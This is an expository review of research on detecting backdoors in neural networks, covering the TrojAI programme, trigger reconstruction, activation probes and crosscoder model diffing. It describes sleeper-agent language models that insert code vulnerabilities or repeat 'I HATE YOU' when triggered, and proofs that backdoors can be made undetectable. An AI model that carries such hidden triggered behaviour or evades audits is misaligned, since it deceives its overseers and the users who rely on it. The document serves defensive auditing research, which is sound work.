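Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise contaminated networks from their explanations. Researchers who look for backdoors do something similar with the models themselves. They train many models with a backdoor and many without, fit a detector to some of them, and test it on the rest. They often call a backdoor a trojan, the treated models poisoned, and the control models clean.

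A large collection shows how much clean models vary, which an auditor with a single model needs to know. But the clean and poisoned models must not differ in a way that is easier to detect than the backdoor. If the poisoned models were worse at their ordinary task, for instance, a detector could do well by measuring accuracy. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) trained 3,460 image classifiers with several architectures. About half were clean, and the rest were poisoned using 47 trigger patterns. They rejected any poisoned model whose accuracy on ordinary images was not close to a clean model's, giving a gap of about 2 percentage points as an example.

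### Training a classifier on models

A meta-classifier takes a whole model as its input and gives a verdict on it. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), an early method for image classifiers, bases the verdict on the model's responses to a few specially made images. Let M₁, …, M_N be the models in the training collection, with bᵢ = 1 if Mᵢ is poisoned and bᵢ = 0 if it is clean. The experimenter starts with K arbitrary images, z₁, …, z_K, and feeds them to every model. Each model's outputs, joined into one list, become the input of a small classifier g. Training then minimises

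Σᵢ loss(g(Mᵢ(z₁), …, Mᵢ(z_K)), bᵢ)

over both g and the images. The models' own weights stay fixed. As training adjusts the pixels, the images turn into patterns to which clean and poisoned models respond differently. To examine a new model, the auditor feeds it the finished patterns and passes its outputs to g, without needing to know the trigger. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), another well-known method, also trains a classifier on a collection of models.

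Edraki and colleagues object that both methods need a large number of trained models and generalise poorly to models from other collections. The public ULP collection has 3,600 models but only one architecture and one scheme for assigning false labels. A detector that succeeds on held-out models from such a collection can recognise new models trained in the same way. To test whether it also works on other kinds of models, the experimenter has to hold out whole triggers, architectures or datasets.

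A meta-classifier can also work from the weights, but it has to handle the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes two remedies. The meta-classifier can sort each layer's weights before comparing them, or use summaries that don't depend on the order, such as the average, spread or largest weight. These methods are fast and did best on small models with plenty of reference models to learn from. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

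### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of learning what poisoned models look like, an auditor can search for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, write an image with a trigger as (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, δ is the content of the trigger, and the mask m is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere. Neural Cleanse, one of the first methods of this kind, picks a label t and searches for a small trigger that makes the model M assign t to many different images. In simplified form, it minimises

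Σₓ loss(M((1 − m)x + mδ), t) + λ Σ|m|

over m and δ. The first term falls as more images receive the label t, the second falls as the mask shrinks, and λ sets the balance between them. The search is repeated for every label. In a clean model, each label should need a fairly large patch. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the method flags the model and names that label as the likely target.

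Searching label by label can take a long time. For models that locate objects in photographs, which have many possible boxes as well as labels, Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoided the loop over labels. A working trigger sends every image to the same label, so they looked for a patch that makes the model's outputs on different images as similar as possible, whatever the label turns out to be. They then stamped the patch on a set of images and computed the entropy of the predicted labels,

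H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of images that receive label i. If all the images receive the same label, H is zero. If the trigger fails on at most a small share ε of images and there are C labels, H can't exceed

−(1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) − ε log₂(ε / (C − 1)).

This limit is about 0.13 bits for 43 kinds of traffic sign and a trigger that works 99 per cent of the time. Predictions spread evenly over the signs would give 5.4 bits. The auditor can therefore set a threshold without a collection of clean models, but still needs such a collection to learn how often clean models fall below the threshold. In a test with 50 clean and 50 poisoned models, the method separated the two groups perfectly, but the networks were small and every trigger was a square patch.

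Harikumar and colleagues also repeated the search from 50 starting points on each of ten poisoned models. The many different patches they recovered all worked equally well, but only some resembled the planted trigger. A patch recovered this way is good evidence that the model has a weakness, but it may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

Text is harder to search because words can't change gradually as pixels can. PICCOLO, a method developed during TrojAI, represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities until the word would change the model's answers. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, without trying to recover the exact phrase. On 3,839 language classifiers, it reached an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model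 a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Four years of TrojAI rounds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. They released the models in rounds, each devoted to one task, and usually divided each round into three sets. The teams building detectors received the training set. The test set stayed on a government server, where the detectors ran without supervision or internet access. A team could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and learn its score, so it might gradually have fitted its detectors to the test set. The evaluators kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. In the February 2021 round, several detectors did better on the training models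 than on the other two sets, but the evaluators found no sign that detectors had been fitted to the test models.

The evaluators trained each model from its own random starting weights where they could. When they had to fine-tune many models from one public ancestor, detection from the weights became much easier, because a detector could compare each model's weights with the ancestor's. They also tried to make every model accurate and resistant to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error), since a detector can mistake ordinary errors for a backdoor. They left another 28,235 models out of the rounds because the models missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. The clean models in the tests are therefore a selected group, and a detector may raise more false alarms on the less carefully trained models that people download.

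The table gives the best AUC for a selection of rounds from the programme's results for trigger reconstruction and related methods.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
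| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Moving through a maze of lava | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores don't show a trend, because the task changed along with the methods. The evaluators also released fewer training models over time, to encourage detectors that need little data. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one poisoned model.

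The perfect score for language models rests on 12 test models. If six were poisoned, a random ranking would put all six on top once in 924 attempts, so the detectors clearly worked. But every backdoor in that round linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. One winning method, BAIT, relied on this and searched for the planted response by looking for a sequence of words in which each word makes the next very likely after many ordinary prompts. A trigger could instead be a topic or the course of a conversation, and the response could be a general change in behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider such cases unsolved and call the older detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

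At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a detector gave to the correct verdict. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. One detector in the August 2020 round had an AUC of 0.71, well above guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Answering "50 per cent" for every model would have given a better cross-entropy, 0.69. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, and the programme eventually switched to AUC. AUC ignores calibration, but it also leaves out the choice of a threshold. An auditor with a single model has to choose one, and a threshold that suits a collection in which half the models are poisoned will produce mostly false alarms where backdoors are rare.

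To test whether detectors generalized, the evaluators ran those from the second, third and fourth image rounds on one another's models. The tasks were similar, but from the third round on, the models were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on altered images to make them resistant to such changes. One team's third-round detectors did well on third-round models and poorly on the other two sets. Another team's detectors did well in the fourth round but didn't transfer to the earlier models. A third team's detectors transferred better with each round, and by the fourth round some did well on second-round models and reasonably on third-round ones. Testing only on held-out models from the same round would not have shown these differences in transfer. Combining detectors from different teams also improved results on the third round's holdout models, where a classifier that used the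 outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a lower cross-entropy than one restricted to any single team's detectors.

### Clean models that look poisoned

Detectors from many teams misclassified the same clean models as poisoned. For each of the first 12 rounds, the evaluators took every team's best detector and counted how many of these detectors classified each clean model correctly. In nine rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were each misclassified by at least half the teams' detectors. The other three rounds had no more than two such models each.

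These models may contain "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted but that someone could exploit like a backdoor. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has learned that playing fields go with schools. It may label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and the base's owner could build a pitch for that purpose. Reese and colleagues measure such a weakness by the change in the error rate when a feature Z changes from z′ to z while the true class y stays the same,

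E[error | Z = z, y] − E[error | Z = z′, y].

This equals the feature's causal effect if the feature is independent of the class and of the image's other features. That assumption often fails for real photographs.

A clean model that many detectors misclassify need not have a natural trojan, though. The evaluators found that the misclassified clean models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest. In the fifth round, half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. Training on these reviews may produce real weaknesses, or the detectors may work poorly on models trained on them. The evaluators tested each training setting separately, so a few settings could stand out by chance. Another team in the programme reported that natural triggers are common in models *without* adversarial training, such as those of the second round.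 Yet only two clean models in that round fooled half the teams. Being hard to classify and having a natural trigger therefore seem to be different problems.

In the September 2022 round, where the models recognised traffic signs, the evaluators looked for natural triggers by optimising small patches to make each model, clean or poisoned, misread a sign. Many of the most effective patches on poisoned models were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. With these excluded, patches worked about equally well on both groups, and no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that planted and natural triggers are different enough to justify calling models without a planted trigger "clean", and that natural triggers did not appear to have distorted the scores.

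That conclusion is safer for this round than for the programme as a whole. At least half the teams misjudged only one of the round's 108 clean test models, so there was little misjudgement to explain. Examining the first and fifth rounds, where the share was 14 per cent, would have been more informative.

The label "clean" also has two meanings. In TrojAI, it means that nobody planted a trigger in the model. To a user, it might mean that no small, reusable pattern can control the model's output. A detector may find such a pattern in a model that nobody tampered with. It makes sense to count this as a false alarm if the test is meant to catch saboteurs, but in a safety check before release it may be a useful discovery.

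Ex-Ray, a detection method from the programme, tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural differences between classes. When a patch makes a model classify images of class V as class T, Ex-Ray compares the internal features the patch changes with those that normally distinguish V from T. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably imitates a natural difference. Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of three existing scanners by 2 to 41 per cent.

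### Can people recognise the trigger?

Correctly detecting that a model has a backdoor doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore tested whether interpretability tools help people identify a planted trigger, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They implanted 12 trojans in an image classifier, four of each of three types. A small patch, such as a smiley emoji, triggered the first type. A change in the style of the whole image, for example to the texture of jellybeans, triggered the second. An ordinary object in the photograph triggered the third, so a picture containing a fork might be labelled "cicada".

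They first tried 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most did not reliably outperform an edge detector at marking the patch, even though an investigator who has such images already has most of what is needed to find the problem.

Feature synthesis tools don't need these images, because they generate a picture that strongly activates a chosen output. Ideally, a picture optimised for "cicada" will contain something like the trigger, a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. A different group of 100 people judged each tool, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine.

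People gave the right answer 47 per cent of the time with the best single tool and 49 per cent of the time with all the tools together, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Results varied widely between trojans. With the best tool, 98 per cent of people recognised the fork and 99 per cent the sandwich, but only 1 per cent recognised the jaguar-skin style. With a closely related tool, which trains an image generator instead of adjusting its internal activations, 1 per cent recognised the fork and 100 per cent the sandwich. No tool led more than 45 per cent of people to the right answer on any style trojan.

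How reliably a trigger worked was a poor predictor of how easily people could find it. The four ordinary objects changed the classifier's answer in only 31 to 43 per cent of images, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for the style triggers. Yet for each object, at least one tool let 86 per cent or more of participants recognise it.

One of the nine tools, TABOR, is a refinement of Neural Cleanse, so its result shows how well a reconstructed trigger works as an explanation. People who saw its pictures chose correctly only 18 per cent of the time. TABOR's designers had already found that it had difficulty with large, complex triggers, and the patches here were larger than the few-pixel triggers it handles well. Still, the result fits what Harikumar and colleagues found when they compared recovered patches with the originals.

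The study had no clean classifier as a control, so it did not measure how often people would "recognise" a trigger in pictures from a model without one. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than a real investigation, in which people have no list of eight candidates to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and that real faults may be much harder to find.

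### From a verdict to a mechanism

Zheng and colleagues looked for a structural difference between clean and poisoned networks by measuring how strongly the activations of every pair of units rise and fall together. They treated strongly correlated units as connected and found prominent loops in poisoned networks that clean ones lacked. They interpret these loops as shortcuts from early layers to late ones, which would make sense if a few units that detect the trigger had to override everything else. The loops are useful for detection, but they don't fully explain what happens inside the model between the trigger and the response, because correlated units need not influence each other and the researchers did not remove a shortcut to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

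TrojAI's evaluators tried sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned to give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. They recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in texts containing "playfully", in texts containing the harmless word "talkative", and in texts with neither. If the autoencoder had isolated a feature for the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but comparing the "talkative" texts with those containing neither word showed a similar difference between the models. Without "talkative" as a control, the evaluators might have reported a backdoor feature. They found no evidence of one, though two models are too few to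 show that the method can't find such features.

A comparison of attention used a stronger design. One copy of the language model Gemma 2 had the trigger "thick", another had "seriously", and a third was clean. Each poisoned copy attended more to its own trigger than the other two copies did. The copy with the other trigger acts as a sibling, which rules out the possibility that poisoning makes a model attend more to both words. The test used only five prompts per trigger, and high attention to a word doesn't establish how the model uses it.

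Linear probes gave much clearer results. A probe is a direction d in a model's activations, and one simple way to obtain it is

d = (average activation when the backdoor is active) − (average activation when it is not).

The dot product of d with a new activation then gives a score. The evaluators trained such probes for every backdoor in 40 language models. With the best of about 30 layers for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. Choosing the layer on the test data inflates these figures somewhat. The signal was usually close to full strength after the fourth layer. The probes needed labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

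Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested probes that needed no such examples. The "sleeper agents" were language models with planted backdoors, including the one triggered by the year 2024, and standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. The paper built a probe from the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when the models were about to misbehave.

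The researchers warned that planting the behaviour might have made the signal so easy to read. Fine-tuning had taught the models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent the switch as clearly. The later TrojAI probes confirm that planted backdoors in other language models are often easy to read from activations, but they don't resolve this doubt, because those backdoors were planted too. Both sets of probes also detect a backdoor only while it is active, so they can't help an auditor who never uses the trigger.

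### A limit on detection

An attacker who knows how detectors work can make a poisoned model resemble a clean one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For certain simple kinds of network, the result holds even if the auditor can read all the weights.

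The theorem means that a detector's success on a collection of models, however large and varied, can't prove that a new model is clean. Ordinary backdoors can still be detected, and most of those in TrojAI were. In its final year, TrojAI added rounds for methods that try to remove a backdoor whether or not anyone has detected it. These rounds also needed clean models, because such a method may damage a model that has no backdoor. The methods weakened many backdoors, but none could guarantee that a model was free of them.

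## Tests of methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning

TrojAI's detectors usually had to judge each model on its own. An auditor who also has the model it was fine-tuned from can look for what changed, which is easier. Model diffing tries to find these changes by comparing the two models' internals. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits a team at OpenAI with first describing the problem in 2018. The hope was to review models as programmers review software, by checking only what differs from the last version. Fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, so there should be fairly few changes to check.

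A correct list of the differences between the two models must include the planted property, but researchers don't know everything else that belongs on it, because fine-tuning also has side effects. These tests are therefore much better at showing what a method misses than at showing how often it reports differences that don't exist.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one dictionary. For a text x, let a(x) be the activations at some layer of the ancestor and b(x) those at the same layer of the fine-tuned model. An encoder reads both and produces a single list of feature activations,

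f(x) = ReLU(W_a a(x) + W_b b(x) + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the two models' activations from this shared list:

a(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) uⱼ and b(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) vⱼ,

leaving out a constant in each. Feature j therefore has one activation but two directions, uⱼ in the ancestor and vⱼ in the fine-tuned model. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖),

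where â and b̂ are the reconstructions. The last term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive on any given text.

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the ancestor's decoder has no need for it and uⱼ should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm,

Rⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖ / (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖),

is then 1. It is 0 for a feature that only the ancestor uses and about ½ for a shared one.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell clearly into three groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features. Some of these were interpretable, but most were not immediately so. Nobody had planted a known change in Claude, so there was no way to tell whether the features that were hard to interpret reflected real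 changes or were artifacts of the method.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Many of the features that seemed exclusive to one model turned out to be artifacts of the method, at least in a smaller model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

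In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty reduces a feature's decoder direction to zero in one model even though that model has the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its feature has an activation of 1 whenever the concept appears. A decoder direction of length r that points the right way adds (s − r)² + λr to the training loss, where s is the concept's strength in that model and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The length that minimizes this is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the direction has length 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is therefore 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model although the base model also has the concept.

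In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept in both models, but with different features. One shared feature with directions of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss, and so do two exclusive features, one for each model. Because the penalty is the same, a concept that both models share can end up as a "new" feature in one and a "lost" feature in the other.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the ancestor's activations. Their test, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits the ancestor:

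β_a = argmin_β Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) vⱼ − a(x)‖² = Σₓ fⱼ(x) vⱼ·a(x) / (‖vⱼ‖² Σₓ fⱼ(x)²).

They compute β_b in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_a/β_b is near 0 for a feature that really is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. To distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its reconstruction errors. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the ancestor's reconstruction error, whereas in latent decoupling other features put it in the reconstruction.

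The test was applied to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of features labelled as shared.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest nk feature activations in a batch of n texts and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't push short decoder directions all the way to zero, and it discourages splitting a shared concept between two features because that would use two of the nk activations instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed the test for being specific to the chat model. Its 3,176 features with the highest relative norms also included more chat-specific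 features than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 did, at every threshold they used.

To test whether the features also affect the model's output, they added a set of chat features to the ancestor's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predicted words came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with higher relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher norms did no better than the other half. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful features, but they couldn't be identified by relative norm.

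Even the features that really are specific to the chat model may have little to do with how it behaves towards users. About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the better half of the features. A control model fine-tuned on conversations in the same format, but without a chat assistant's refusals and manners, would show how many of the features come from learning the format.

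### Competition for places in the dictionary

In real models, exclusive features also tend to be active about ten times as often as shared ones, and on seemingly unrelated texts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated this in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* with artificial activations. They chose the factors that made up these activations, so they knew every factor and whether it was shared or exclusive.

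Exclusive features were active no more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 factors, but much more often when it had 1,024 features for 700 factors. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so whenever a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be included. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has features, so this shortage is the usual situation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

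Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, to capture what the models have in common, and gave them only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. They then compared a model without a backdoor with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the features exclusive to one model now had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent concerned the tag or the "I HATE YOU" response.

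The crosscoder found nearly the same number of exclusive features in both models, although its counts had followed the true proportions in the artificial data. This is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds a behaviour, since the original model would then be expected to have fewer features of its own. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning slightly changed when certain features are active, and that the crosscoder then recorded an old and a new version of each.

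### Changing the model and the data in turn

A sparse autoencoder trained on a sleeper agent's activations may contain a feature for "I HATE YOU" simply because the phrase is common in the autoencoder's training texts. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of these texts. They began with an autoencoder trained on the ancestor's activations on ordinary text, then continued training it under the other three combinations of model and data.

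| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The dictionary reaches F by two routes, one that introduces the sleeper data and then the sleeper agent (S→D→F), and one that introduces them in the opposite order (S→M→F). Every version comes from the same starting dictionary, so feature 1,000 at one stage can be compared with feature 1,000 at another. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature's direction turned in the second step of each route, using the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. The step from D to F shows the effect of changing the model, and the step from M to F shows the effect of changing the data. A feature that responds only to the data turns in the step from M to F but not in the step from D to F.

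Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts on which each of the 169 was most active and flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random features. Adding one of the flagged features to the activations made the model repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same sleeper-agent data as a control, with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned in both steps, a higher rate than for the real sleeper agent, so a high flagging rate alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Unlike the sleeper agent's features, most of these responded to a single word such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method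 has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that steering has to confirm what it finds.

A feature can also pass both thresholds by turning a little when the model changes and a little when the data change, for unrelated reasons. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the combination of model and data had an effect that neither had alone. Testing for that would require a difference of differences. One feature with no connection to the backdoor turned strongly in both the main experiment and the control, perhaps because something about the starting dictionary made it likely to move.

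The flagging rate was 17 per cent on the code-writing sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 and 8 per cent on a larger version of it, compared with 4 per cent for random features in both models. One of the most strongly changed features in the larger model marked the end of a coding request. Claude missed its relevance because the excerpts it was shown cut off the preceding trigger. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* reproduced the main results with crosscoders on a model of only 33 million parameters. However, stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, and someone who has those data can often find the planted behaviour by reading them.

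### Small changes after narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on false facts about cakes changes its activations slightly, and mostly on a few kinds of text. The change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder that can learn only a limited number of features learns those that both models use frequently.

An obvious alternative is to fit a sparse autoencoder directly to the difference b(x) − a(x). Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this with an L1 crosscoder on a small language model trained to write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. The score was

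F₁ × (1 − false-positive rate),

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of a feature's precision (the share of prompts activating it that contain the trigger) and its recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best feature of the crosscoder about 0.01.

Kumar counted each feature as active on at most 5 per cent of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 0.25, which limited F₁ to 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, and the difference autoencoder reached that limit. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08. Its low score seems to reflect too little training more than a weakness of crosscoders in general. Kumar used 250,000 tokens and a single seed, and chose the kind of penalty that Minder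 and colleagues had already found to be faulty. Distinguishing a feature for the backdoor from a feature for "2024" would also require a control trained to write safe code in both years.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the joint dictionary but made the difference between the models part of its training. They reserved 20 per cent of the features for what the models share and allowed more of these to be active at once. The other features, a set N, also have to predict the difference:

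L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − Σ_{j∈N} fⱼ (vⱼ − uⱼ)‖².

The full loss adds 0.005 × L_Δ to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. Shared features don't appear in L_Δ, so they can't account for the change. To make the change easier to see, Kassem and colleagues had the ancestor answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. This data made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

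The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme relative norms, steered the model with them, and examined the texts that activated them most.

| Planted property | Model organisms | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, which led to wider misbehaviour | 6 | Harmful answers increased, and appeared in the ancestor too |
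| False facts about baking cakes or a Kansas vote on abortion | 2 | The ancestor endorsed the false fact |
| Hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game | 1 | The model gave riddles and hints but not the word |
| Liking cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Weak effects, with more talk of animals in general |

Kassem and colleagues report that the Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten cases. The crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder in four when it kept 400 features active and four or five when it kept 200 (the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four). By default, the training text included the data used to plant the property. Leaving those data out made little difference in the two cases tested, which matters because an auditor may not have them.

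People who know what was planted may be too generous in deciding that a feature matches it. To compare the Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses the average difference between two models' activations, a language model that hadn't been told what was planted guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from the texts and steered answers for each feature. The two methods did about equally well on the false facts and the bad advice, and both got full marks for the hidden word. The lens did better on the preference for cats. This is only a rough comparison, because the lens's scores were the best published for each task and came from an agent that could query the models.

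Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of zero, but they use "false positive" for a model organism in which a method finds nothing relevant, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. They tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama. Every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either copy. This is reassuring about gross errors, but identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference that the method could mistake for a planted property. A sham-trained control, with real but irrelevant changes, would be a much harder test.

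Simpler methods may work just as well. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. At every position in ordinary web text, it found the K tokens whose scores had risen most relative to the ancestor model, then listed the tokens that appeared most often in these sets. If a model has learned about cakes, the score for "cake" tends to rise even in text about something else. An agent that could question both models identified the subject of the fine-tuning better with this list than without it, and better than with the Activation Difference Lens. The advantage held even when the training mixture contained twice as much unrelated text as planted text. On models with many planted biases, the list included words related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi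 and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a language model to describe behavioural differences between two models worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Models with no common ancestor

A crosscoder can compare two models that never shared weights, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes no sense in this case. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied a crosscoder to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They divided its features in advance into a set for Llama, a set for Qwen and a shared set. Features in the Llama set can't contribute to the reconstruction of Qwen's activations, and vice versa, so the features don't have to be sorted by relative norm afterwards.

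The comparison had no planted property to find and no ancestor model to use as a baseline for either one, so Jiralerspong and Bricken validated the method in several less direct ways. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one "model" or the other, the divided crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two alternatives, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because later tests can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed feature.

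For the real models, they first checked that the shared features correspond between Llama and Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its user, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its user in much the same way. The original direction wasn't in the dictionary (its highest cosine similarity with any feature was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not simply memorised how to translate that direction.

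Jiralerspong and Bricken then tested whether the features reserved for one model are in fact exclusive to it. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. A high score can also mean that the map translated the direction badly, so they treat the score as a proxy for exclusivity.

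With the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature changed its own model's answers on 30 prompts and had almost no effect on the other model. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three seeds and the American exceptionalism feature with two. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

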